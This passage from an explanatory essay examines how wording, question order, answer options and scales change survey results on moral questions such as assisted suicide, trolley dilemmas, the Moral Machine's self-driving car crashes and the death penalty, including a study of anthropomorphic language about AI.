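Pollsters can describe an act in identical words and still ask for different verdicts on it. In Gallup's 2013 poll, 51% said the law should let doctors help a patient commit suicide, while 45% said doctor-assisted suicide is morally acceptable and 49% said it is wrong. The gap was wider among Republicans in 2007, who favoured legalisation by 49% to 45% but called the practice morally wrong by 54% to 39% (Carroll, 2007, *Public Divided Over Moral Acceptability of Doctor-Assisted Suicide*).

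People can consistently think an act is wrong and want it to be legal. In 2024, 86% of Americans told Gallup that extramarital affairs are morally wrong, but someone can agree without wanting a law against them. Reporting a majority for legalisation as a majority who think the act is right would therefore be an error.

People may also answer differently when asked what they would do themselves. In 2005, 59% told Gallup they would consider ending their own lives by painless means if they had an incurable disease and were in severe pain. In the same poll, 49% called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable. Some people may be willing to consider something they believe is wrong. It's at least as likely that they responded to the description, because the question about their own lives mentioned severe pain and a painless method, while the moral question used only the phrase "doctor assisted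 suicide".

The same problem affects the comparison between law and morality. Gallup's legal question describes a patient who is incurable, in severe pain and asking to die, while its moral question gives none of these details. In 2024, 66% said yes to the legal question and 53% to the moral one, a gap of 13 points. A 2025 survey by Lifeway Research, a Christian research organisation, described the patient in its moral question too. Catholic News Agency's *New study shows just over half of Americans support a right to assisted suicide* reports that 51% thought it morally acceptable for someone with a painful terminal disease to ask for a doctor's help in dying. According to Lifeway (2025), 55% thought doctors should be able to give that help. The gap was only 4 points, which suggests that much of Gallup's gap comes from the missing details rather than the difference between "legal" and "moral".

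Gallup's moral acceptability figures have since fallen. *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, Gallup's report on its May 2026 poll, describes opinion on doctor-assisted suicide as nearly evenly split. Smith's *Americans Are of Two Minds About the "Moral Acceptability" of Suicide* gives the figures as 49% acceptable and 45% not, compared with 21% and 70% for "suicide" with no mention of a doctor. Smith, who opposes assisted suicide, calls this difference a paradox because he thinks both questions are about the same issue.

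The 28-point gap seems less paradoxical if respondents picture different people. "Doctor assisted" suggests a dying patient, while "suicide" on its own may suggest a healthy person in despair. Yi suggests that the stigma attached to the word "suicide" lowers support for doctor-assisted suicide. It may well do so, but it can't explain this gap, because the word appears in both questions.

Some people would rather not give a moral verdict. In spring 2025, Pew asked Americans whether physician-assisted death was morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. The answers split 34%, 35% and 29%, so none had a majority. Pew reported that about six in ten Americans see it as acceptable or not a moral issue, which combines two of the answers.

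Polls like these can't isolate the effect of the verdict word, because too much else changes along with it. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara et al., 2010) kept the stories the same and varied the word. People judged 15 short stories, including the trolley problem, and were asked whether the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", depending on the version of the question. They were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. The differences were small, and the researchers concluded that studies using different words can legitimately be compared.

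In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) gave 660 people three dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. They asked for a verdict in one of seven terms and varied what they told people about whether the act was legal. This information influenced verdicts in all seven terms, most strongly when the question was whether the act was impermissible. A pollster who asks what is "permissible" may therefore be collecting moral opinions mixed with beliefs about the law, which would make the answers less useful for deciding what the law should be.

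### Human-like language about AI

Critics of how people write about AI often argue, similarly, that if journalists write that a system "thinks" or "decides", readers will overestimate what it can do and may blame it for harms its makers caused. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this anthropomorphic language changes people's views.

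Between January and May 2026, researchers recruited Americans online and randomly assigned them to read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which pick what people see on services such as Netflix. The researchers had edited each text into two versions, one with human-like language and one without, which made four groups. For example, one version of a passage about language models mentions "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other mentions "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained.

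Participants answered questions before and after reading. To measure whom they held responsible, the researchers described harms involving AI, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and had participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. To measure fears about control, they asked how much participants agreed with several statements, for example that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI systems. They also asked about jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

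For each result they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data would be if the language had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. Of the 13 measures across the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12, including all those on responsibility and control. It was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. For recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on developers' share of the blame, even though the version without human-like language repeatedly named companies as the ones using the systems to influence people, which might have been expected to increase that share.

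Reading the articles about catastrophic risks did lower people's opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues included these articles to show that their survey could detect a change after one reading, and for those two topics it could. But the same articles produced no clear change in views about responsibility or loss of control, so the questions on these topics may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of wording either. For language models considered separately, the results on the AI system's own responsibility and on loss of control were inconclusive.

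The experiment is good evidence that one session of reading about AI "thinking" doesn't greatly change people's opinions, though the researchers acknowledge that years of such reading might. They used human-like language only in the texts and gave every group the same survey questions, whereas Gallup and Pew put the word "suicide" in the question itself. A pollster who asks whether an AI system "decided" to harm someone could still get a different answer from one who asks whether it "produced a harmful output".

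## The order of cases and answers

A pollster can change the answers to a question without rewording it, either by asking another question first or by changing the order of the possible answers.

### Switch and footbridge

Most research on how one moral case affects judgments of the next uses two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the *switch* case, someone can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path. People tend to approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing, although both actions kill one person to save five.

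Petrinovich and O'Neill gave people several dilemmas in one order or the reverse, and asked how much they agreed with each act on a scale from −5 to +5. One series contained the switch case and two cases in which killing a healthy person would save five dying ones. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the results and found that the switch case averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came after the other two. Ratings of those two cases hardly changed. In another series, with only trolley cases, the switch case was again rated lower when it came last, but the rating for pushing did not change.

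Petrinovich and O'Neill reported a clear order effect only for the series of trolley cases. They tested whether the whole pattern of answers changed, whereas the reanalysis tested each case separately. The 1.4-point drop in the other series comes from about 60 people and is barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Later experiments found the same pattern, though. In a study by Lanteri and colleagues (2008), whose results Wiegmann and colleagues review, 94% of people called diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, and 78% did when they had just judged the footbridge case. For pushing, the figures were 46% and 48%. According to Demaree-Cotton, the share who thought diverting the trolley was morally *obligatory* fell from 34% to 11%.

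A drop from 94% to 78% still leaves a large majority. Wiegmann and colleagues designed an experiment that might reverse a majority. They suspected that people are more likely to carry a judgment from one case to the next when the two look alike, so they put three intermediate cases between pushing and switching, each slightly different from its neighbours. In all five, a railway employee could save three workers from a runaway train, but a stranger would die. Fifty people rated whether he should do it on a scale from 1 to 6. Half began with the switch and finished with the push, and the other half saw the cases in reverse order.

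The average rating for the switch was 4.08 among people who judged it first and 2.68 among people who judged it last. Opposition to diverting the train was 32% in the first group and 68% in the second, so the majority opinion reversed. It also reversed in two of the intermediate cases. The average rating for pushing was 2.16 in both groups.

The individual answers show how this happened. Of the 25 people who began with the push, 20 said Karl shouldn't do it, and only three of those 20 approved of his act by the time they reached the switch. Of the 17 people who began by approving of the switch, 11 disapproved by the time they reached the push.

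With 25 people in each group, either majority could be due to chance, though the gap between them probably isn't. The percentages are also rough. In a pilot study, 15% of the 20 people who judged only the switch case were against it, compared with 32% of those who judged it first in the series, although neither group had yet seen another case. Demaree-Cotton also raises a milder version of her doubt about the disease problem, because each question asked only whether Karl "should" act, although the researchers had told people at the start to answer in terms of morality.

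Order can also affect judgments about more ordinary cases. Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996) about a man who lies to sell a car that is likely to break down. When people judged the lie to a stranger first, 88% rated the same lie to a friend as worse, compared with 66% when they judged the lie to the friend first. In another story, people compared a harmful act with an omission. When they judged the omission first, 66% rated the act as worse, but only 39% did when they judged the act first.

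These results resemble the trolley results. People who rate the milder case first can still condemn the worse one more strongly, while people who rate the worse case first often give the milder one the same rating.

### Why the influence mostly runs one way

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify forbidding an action but not permitting one. Someone who first forbids the push looks for a reason, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and then notices that the reason also applies to the switch. Someone who first permits the switch doesn't look for a principle, so she has none to apply to the push.

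Another explanation is that pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction, which an earlier, calmer judgement can't change but which affects the judgements that follow. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between them.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, offer a more exact account, which they tested in five experiments on the direction of influence. They propose that a case draws attention to one part of its causal structure, and that people carry that focus to the next case if they can find a matching part there. The footbridge case draws attention to the path from the act to the victim's death. The switch case also contains such a path, but people who see it alone tend to focus on the five survivors, while those who have just seen the footbridge case notice the victim. When the switch case comes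 first, it draws attention to an act that saves five people directly. This focus does not carry over to the footbridge case, because the five are saved there only through the victim's death.

None of these accounts settles whether the later judgement is worse than the earlier one. People who rated the switch case after the push case may simply have thought harder about the man on the side-track. Those who began with the switch case couldn't go back and rate it again with the same thought in mind, because the computer didn't allow it.

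### Professional philosophers

Philosophers know these cases well, and many have settled views about them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study of the subject, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. The order of the cases affected all the groups' judgments about equally.

In one pair of cases, a person either snatches a life preserver from someone who is drowning or fails to offer their own. Demaree-Cotton reports that 38% of philosophers rated the two equally bad when the snatching came first and 25% when it came second, a shift of 13 points. The shift was 19 points among other academics, 11 among non-academics, and 21 among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics.

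The order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed a general principle. After the cases, participants considered a version of the *doctrine of double effect*, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This is the standard philosophical reason for treating the footbridge and the switch differently. Among philosophers who had seen the side-effect cases first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen the other cases first. Philosophers who had just rated the two cases as equally bad had some reason to reject a principle that separates them, and many seem to have done so.

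*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) was a larger follow-up that gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the bias. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. They judged the switch case and either a push or a *drop*, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. They rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

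| Case | Average when judged first | Average when judged second | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The average verdict on the switch therefore moved from slightly good to slightly bad. People who had just judged the switch also rated pushing as a little less bad. Smaller studies had found no change in verdicts on pushing, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman had about 700 ratings of the push, enough to detect a shift too small to show up among 50 people. So order affects both verdicts, but mostly the one on the switch.

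Order also reversed the majority on whether two killings are morally equivalent. When the switch came first, 46% gave the switch and the drop the same rating, and the rest rated the drop as worse. When the drop came first, 70% rated them the same. (These figures exclude the 2% of participants who rated the switch as worse than the drop.) Participants were not asked directly whether the two acts were equivalent, so the majorities are inferred from their ratings.

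People who were made to pause and think took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much. The pause had not helped with the disease problem either. Philosophers who specialised in ethics were no less affected by order than other philosophers. The share of them who rated their two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when the switch case came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between those rises was not statistically significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons, so it would be rash to conclude that expertise makes order effects larger.

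The effect on principles did not reappear. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing the switch first and 62% after seeing it second, but only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to those of 2012, too few for a proper comparison. *Which* cases philosophers had judged did affect their answers about another principle. When asked whether harming one person face to face to help several others is morally better or worse than doing it less personally, 32% of those who had judged the drop said "better", compared with 22% of those who had judged the push. The general principles that philosophers endorse can therefore depend on which examples they have just read. One study found that the order of the examples also matters, and one did not.

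### Judgements about which reasons count

Some philosophers reply that verdicts are the wrong thing to test, because moral knowledge begins with judgements about reasons, and these should be stable. They expect that even people who waver over whether to divert the trolley will consistently judge that a death counts against doing it.

In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) ran three experiments on order effects with 866 people in Britain. Participants rated how far they agreed that one person's death counts against an act, or that preventing five deaths counts in its favour. A majority accepted both claims in every order. Andow concludes that any order effects on these judgements are minor, and that critics now have to show otherwise.

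His own figures still show a sizable order effect. In the last of the three experiments, which had the clearest wording, 93% of people who saw the switch case first agreed that preventing five deaths is at least one moral reason to divert the trolley. Among people who had just read about pushing someone off a bridge, 75% agreed. The averages and standard deviations imply an effect size (d) of about 0.7, slightly larger than the effect on verdicts about the switch in the 2015 study of philosophers. A majority still agreed because agreement started at 93%. The same 18-point shift would have reversed a 55 to 45 majority.

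### The abortion questions

The best-known order effect in policy polls comes from a split-ballot experiment that Schuman and Presser ran in 1979. They asked Americans whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 61% said yes. When it followed a question about abortion where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48% said yes. About 84% said yes to the question about a defect in either position.

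The usual explanation for this is contrast: not wanting another child seems a weaker reason for an abortion after a question about a serious birth defect. A wish to be consistent can't explain it, because most people had just said yes to one abortion question, which should have made them readier to say yes to the next. Another possibility is that people who hear the general question first say yes partly because they have cases such as birth defects in mind, while people who have already answered about those cases take the general question to be about everyone else. If so, the two groups were answering somewhat different questions. We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right.

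In other polls, people do keep their answers consistent. In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters do the same, 73% said yes. People who had just claimed a right for American reporters found it hard to refuse it to communist ones. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller gap, 55% against 75%.

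An approving answer to the first question lowered support for the second in the abortion poll but raised it in the poll about reporters. A pollster who knows only that two questions are related can't predict whether the first will raise or lower support for the second.

### The order of the answer options

People also favour some answers because of their position in the list. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) studied a survey in which interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty and obedience, and asked them to choose the most important. Some people received the list in reverse order. People were more likely to choose a quality when it was near the top of the card than when it was near the bottom.

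Krosnick and Alwin attribute this to many respondents settling for the first answer that seems good enough. Early options gain when people read the list from a card, because they start at the top. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, respondents can't stop to consider each option and they remember the last ones most easily, so late options gain. The effect on the list of qualities was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, which fits the idea that people take this shortcut when a question is difficult.

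Holbrook and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction about listening with 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone polls, all on questions with two possible answers. Where order mattered, people were mostly drawn to the answer they heard last, particularly when the question was hard to follow. An online poll and a telephone poll can therefore push people towards opposite answers even when both use the same words in the same order.

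### What random rotation removes

The standard remedy is to randomly assign respondents to different orders, which works well for answer options. Suppose 54% of people would support a ban if order had no influence, and that whichever answer people hear last gains 6 points. A pollster who always reads "support" last will find 60% in favour, and one who always reads "oppose" last will find 48%. If half the sample hears each order, the total is 54%. Pew Research Center, for example, asks whether abortion should be legal in all cases, most cases, few or none, and reverses the list for half the sample. It reverses the options rather than shuffling them because a shuffled scale would confuse people.

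The bias cancels out only if both answers gain equally from coming last. If undecided people find "oppose" easier to fall back on, "oppose" will gain more, and some of the bias will remain in the total.

Rotation also doesn't remove the effect of order from individual answers. In the example, at least 12 people in every 100 would have answered differently in the other order, and the pollster can't tell which ones. This matters little for a headline percentage, but more for anyone who wants to know what particular people think or how many hold two views at once.

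Rotating whole questions is less effective, because one question's influence on another depends on its content as well as its position. If Schuman and Presser had pooled the two halves of their sample, they would have reported about 54% support on the general abortion question. That figure averages answers given without the other question and answers given straight after it, and there is no reason to think it is closer to people's real opinion than either half's result. In the experiment about Karl, pooling the two orders gives exactly 50% against diverting the train, although neither group was evenly split.

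A pollster who wants to know what people think of a case by itself can ask about it first or show each person only one case. Either way, no earlier question can affect the total or the individual answers, but covering many cases requires a larger sample.

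## The answers respondents are allowed to give

Respondents have to choose from the answers the pollster offers, so a view that isn't among them can't appear in the results.

The best-known dispute about answer options concerns the *Moral Machine*, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built to ask what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and regions.

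### Choosing between two crashes

Each dilemma on the site shows two possible crashes, and the visitor clicks on the one she prefers. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the example of a car that can't stop for two women and a child crossing the road. If it stays on course it kills the child, and if it swerves it kills the women. The visitor can't answer that the car should ignore the child's age.

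One choice says little about her reasons. If she has the car stay on course, she may want to save as many people as possible, or she may just dislike swerving. The researchers therefore gave visitors 13 dilemmas per round and varied nine attributes, at least two in each dilemma. They then used a statistical method called *conjoint analysis* to estimate how much each attribute mattered. The weight of an attribute is

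ΔPr = Pr(spared, with the attribute) − Pr(spared, with its opposite)

averaged over everything else that varied. When a crash sets women against men, the visitor spares one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A weight of 0.12 for women therefore means that visitors spared the women in about 56% of such crashes and the men in about 44%.

| Visitors tended to spare | Weight | Implied share of choices |
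|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger people over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Law-abiding people over lawbreakers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit people over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Those whom the car would miss by staying on course | 0.06 | 53% |

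These weights are averages over decisions, so they don't show how many people hold a view. A weight of 0.12 could mean that every visitor leaned slightly towards saving women, or that 12% always saved women and the other 88% ignored gender, and so saved women about half the time. By the same arithmetic, even the large weight for younger people is compatible with a slight majority thinking that a car should ignore age.

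### A third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that visitors to the Moral Machine had favored some lives over others because they had no way to ask for equality. Their first study had 1,174 participants in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, sampled to resemble each country's population. They randomly assigned 1,129 of them to a forced choice, such as whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat men's and women's lives equally. Both groups answered eight such questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except humans and pets.

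When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% said that cars should save women. When they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. At most 2.1% then chose to save women, so at least 85% of respondents would have changed their answer once equal treatment was an option. By comparison, the two descriptions in the disease problem produced a gap of 50 points.

The majority can reverse in this way without anyone being inconsistent. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender can still choose women over men when the survey requires a choice. It would therefore be wrong to report the 87.7% as the share of people who want cars to favour women.

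Even the two forced-choice studies gave different margins. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared women about 56% of the time, compared with 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's study. Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer. In the Moral Machine, something else in the crash would often have mattered more to a visitor with the same slight preference.

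Bigman and Gray saw that people might have liked the third answer only because it alone didn't mention killing. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer also mentioned killing, but had the car choose its victim "without considering whether it is a man or a woman". The results for gender are below, along with those for age and number, which Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair take from the supplementary tables.

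| Question | Forced choice | "Treat equally" offered | Reworded third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% treat equally | 92.6% ignore gender |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% treat equally, 22.2% save children | 61.1% ignore age, 38.8% save children |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 60.0% save more, 39.7% treat equally | 81.6% save more, 17.9% ignore the number |

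Large majorities in the second study also wanted cars to ignore fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The one exception was obeying the law, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed it over people who broke it. In the first study, equal treatment had been the most common answer even to that question. People may see obeying the law as a choice that someone can fairly be held responsible for, unlike being old or male.

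In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. But this question has the same fault that Bigman and Gray found in the Moral Machine. Someone who wanted cars to save children without favouring the rich could not choose a car that did so, and may have picked the first because it seemed less bad.

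### The Moral Machine team's reply

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that how preferences are measured can affect the results, but defended their own method and criticised the alternative.

They pointed out that a visitor who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it herself, because every dilemma contained at least one other difference to base a choice on. If millions had done so, age would have come last of the nine attributes, but it came third. This is a good reply to the claim that hardly anybody wants age to count, but a weaker one to the claim that most people don't, because 49% of visitors could have produced all of age's weight. The argument also assumes that visitors thought of a policy the site never mentioned and kept to it through 13 dilemmas. For gender, the same reasoning arguably supports Bigman and Gray, since a weight of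 0.12 is about what one would expect if most visitors had ignored gender.

Their second criticism was that the wording left out "kill". "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds harmless even though one of them will die. They suggested that it would be equally accurate to say "the self driving car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Nobody tested that wording, but Bigman and Gray's second study used one somewhere between the two. Awad and colleagues compared the supplementary tables and found that support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower in the second study on half of the questions.

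A change of that size could reverse many majorities, and it came from rewording the option meant to correct the Moral Machine's results. Some of the change may have had another cause, because the participants in the second study were all Americans from a different online panel, not a random half of the original sample. The objection matters a great deal for age and the number of lives, but hardly at all for gender, where support for equality fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%.

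The team also had its own unpublished results. After their 13 decisions, visitors could choose to see a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted the two treated equally could put it in the middle. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers the settings of 585,531 users.

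Visitors showed the same strong preferences on the slider as in the crashes for saving humans, more lives, younger people and pedestrians who cross legally. Their preferences for saving women, fit people and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course, had been weak in the crashes, and the most common slider setting for each was the middle. Only social status gave a clearly different result. Visitors had tended to save people of higher status in the crashes, but on the slider they mostly asked for equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the crashes revealed a bias that visitors would be unhappy to see a car act on.

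More than half a million people could ask for equality on age, and most of them didn't. The main doubt is that each slider started from an estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the choices she had just made. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may not have wanted to contradict themselves. The pattern was much the same among people who had moved the relevant slider, so untouched sliders don't fully explain it. Still, a slider that starts near the baby may well end up closer to the baby than one that starts in the middle.

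The two teams' numbers on age are closer than their conclusions. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 38.8% of people wanted cars to save children, and nearly everyone else wanted them to ignore age. The Moral Machine's method would convert those answers to a weight of about 0.39, compared with its actual weight of 0.49. The teams disagree largely about whether to report the average strength of a preference or the number of people who hold it. The same calculation for status gives at most 0.15, compared with an actual weight of 0.35, so the gap seen on the sliders is present here too.

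Awad and colleagues leave open whether the methods measure one stable set of preferences or "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified".

### What equal treatment means in a crash

If a car must hit either a man or a woman, its programmers can't work out what it should do from an instruction to treat them equally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equality" combined *impartiality* with a decision rule. Impartiality, a concept they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert, only rules out certain influences on a decision, in this case the victims' personal characteristics. The decision rule determines who is hit, for example by having the car stay on course, choose at random, or swerve every other time.

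Impartial rules can have different results. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is not, staying on course always kills her, while a random choice gives them both the same chance. If three people are on one side and one is on the other, a random choice puts the three at the same risk as the one. The 39.7% who asked cars to treat larger and smaller groups equally may not have meant this, since someone who counts every life equally has a good reason to save the three.

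Some earlier studies offered random choice as the only impartial option, and the researchers concluded that people like to leave such decisions to chance. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suspected that people chose it because it was the only way to be impartial.

One study asked 102 people about three pairs of victims: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Everyone saw each pair three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third answer. People chose the impartial answer 76.1% of the time when it was staying on course, 67.0% when it was random choice and 61.1% when it was alternation. Since the same people saw all three rules, the ranking can't be due to differences between groups.

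Averaged over the three rules, 89.5% of the answers were impartial on gender and 73.5% on status, but only 41.2% were impartial on age, and the other 58.8% favored saving the young. Bigman and Gray had found majorities for equality on age in both of their studies (77.3% and 61.1%). The researchers think the likely reason for the difference is that people had to accept a specific rule instead of a general promise of equality. This is plausible but unproven, because the study had 102 participants and none of them saw the older wording.

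Staying on course was the most popular rule even though it had the lowest weight in the Moral Machine. A consideration too weak to outweigh a child's life can still break a tie, and once someone has decided to ignore age, gender and status, there may be little else to decide by. The researchers add that staying on course doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone.

Even this rule would probably lose its majority in some crashes. In one example, a car is heading for a mother and her child. Swerving one way would save the mother, swerving the other way would save the child, and staying on course would kill both. Respondents could give a sensible answer only if the survey offered a combination of rules, such as saving as many people as possible and then choosing at random.

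### The death penalty and its alternative

A question can also leave out an option by asking whether people favour something without naming the alternative. Gallup has long asked Americans, "Are you in favor of the death penalty for a person convicted of murder?" It has also asked which is the better penalty for murder, the death penalty or "life imprisonment, with absolutely no possibility of parole", rotating their order.

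| Year | Favour the death penalty, asked alone | Death penalty is the better penalty | Life without parole is the better penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 65% | 47% | 48% |
| 2019 | 56% | 36% | 60% |

Offering life without parole as an alternative removed the majority for the death penalty in 2006 and produced a majority against it in 2019. The 2006 figures come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Gallup Poll Reveals Growing Number of Americans Favors Life Without Parole*, and the 2019 figures come from Gallup.

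At least 20 in every 100 Americans must have favoured the death penalty in 2019 without calling it the better punishment. These people may think that the law should allow executions while hoping that courts usually choose prison. Or they may hear the first question as a choice between execution and a sentence that lets murderers out after some years. The two-penalty question names an alternative and also rules out release, so the polls can't separate these explanations. Gallup could test this by giving half the sample a version that offers "life imprisonment" and doesn't mention parole.

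When the question was last asked alone, in October 2026, 49% favoured the death penalty, the first figure below 50% since 1971 (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). If the gap between the questions is still about 20 points, around 30% would now call the death penalty the better punishment. That is a guess, because such gaps can change quickly. The gap between Gallup's two questions on assisted dying shrank from 19 points to 2 in two years.

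Naming an alternative doesn't always turn people against a policy. During the 1980s and 1990s, majorities consistently told Gallup that the death penalty was better than life in prison. But respondents had to choose between the two penalties, so those who thought the right sentence depends on the murder couldn't say so. Similarly, visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't ask a car to ignore gender.

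### Respondents with no opinion

Whether support for the death penalty lost its majority in 2026 depends on how one counts people who took neither side. According to Angelus News' *Poll*, 45% were opposed, which leaves 6% who gave neither answer. Support was 49% among all respondents but 52% among those who took a side. The Greek news site iefimerida reports a margin of error of 4 points, so neither figure shows whether true support was above or below 50%.

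In 1957, Gallup found 47% in favour of the death penalty, 34% against and 18% with no opinion. Supporters made up less than half of all respondents but 58% of those with an opinion. A pollster who leaves out the undecided, or presses them until they choose, can therefore report a majority where another pollster finds none.

People who are pressed for an answer may not divide like everyone else, and a missing "don't know" option doesn't explain every difference between polls. Pew Research Center's *Greater support for death penalty in online panel surveys than telephone surveys* compares results from the two methods. In September 2019, 55% were in favour and 40% against by telephone, while 65% were in favour and 34% against online. The share who took neither side was 5% by telephone and 1% online. Even if that whole difference had gone to "favour", it would account for only 4 of the 10 extra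 points, and it wouldn't explain why opposition was lower online. People may be more willing to express support for executions online than to an interviewer.

### Scales and midpoints

A scale can show how firmly people hold a view, which a yes-or-no question can't. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor the death penalty for those convicted of murder* (2026) reports a survey of 3,554 American adults in which 30% strongly favoured the death penalty, 36% somewhat favoured it, 20% somewhat opposed it and 13% strongly opposed it. In total, 66% were in favour, but 56% chose one of the two "somewhat" answers, so most Americans don't hold a strong view either way.

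Three months later, Gallup asked a yes-or-no question and found 17 points less support than Pew had. Pew's scale may have contributed, since "somewhat favour" is an easier answer for a hesitant person than a plain yes. But Gallup polled by telephone and Pew online, and that difference alone accounted for about 10 points in 2019. Gallup also began its poll the day after a failed execution in Tennessee. Only a split ballot could isolate the effect of the scale.

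Scales can also misrepresent majority opinion when researchers report only the average. Suppose six people in ten rate an act 3 on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), and the other four rate it 7. The average is 4.6, on the "right" side of the midpoint of 4, although the majority think the act is wrong.

Pew's scale has no midpoint, so people in the middle had to lean one way. The Moral Machine's sliders had a midpoint, which changed the result for social status. In the crash scenarios, where visitors had to let somebody die, their choices gave higher status a weight of 0.35. But the most common slider setting was the middle, which visitors could choose if they had no preference or thought a car should ignore status.

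But the middle of the slider had no label. A visitor could have chosen it because she thought all lives count equally, because she couldn't decide, or because she didn't think cars should make such choices. The first reason is a moral view that a programmer could act on, and the second is closer to "don't know". A midpoint lets respondents avoid stating a false preference, but the pollster still has to ask what they mean by it.

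### Agreeing with the statement

Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement. Some respondents tend to agree regardless of its content, which is known as *agreement bias* or acquiescence. Schuman and Presser's two opposing statements about crime allow a rough estimate of how many people do this. One statement blames individuals more than social conditions, and the other blames social conditions more than individuals.

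Suppose everyone answered and nobody would disagree with both statements. Then the 43.2% who rejected the statement blaming society consistently blame individuals, the 40.4% who rejected the statement blaming individuals consistently blame society, and the remaining 16.4% would agree with either statement. Neither consistent group is a majority, so which side appeared to win depended on the people who would agree with either statement.

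Asking people to choose between two opposing statements, rather than to agree or disagree with one, removes the advantage of "agree". When Pew's July 2026 survey did this for the death penalty, 68% chose the statement that it is morally justified for crimes like murder, and 28% chose the statement that it is morally wrong even for those crimes.

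## How large the shifts are and when they change the majority

The changes described so far moved answers by between a few and 85 percentage points, and the largest shifts are the easiest to remember. To estimate a typical shift, researchers collect every experiment of a given kind, including the unremarkable ones, and average the results in a *meta-analysis*.

### The average effect of "saved" and "lost"

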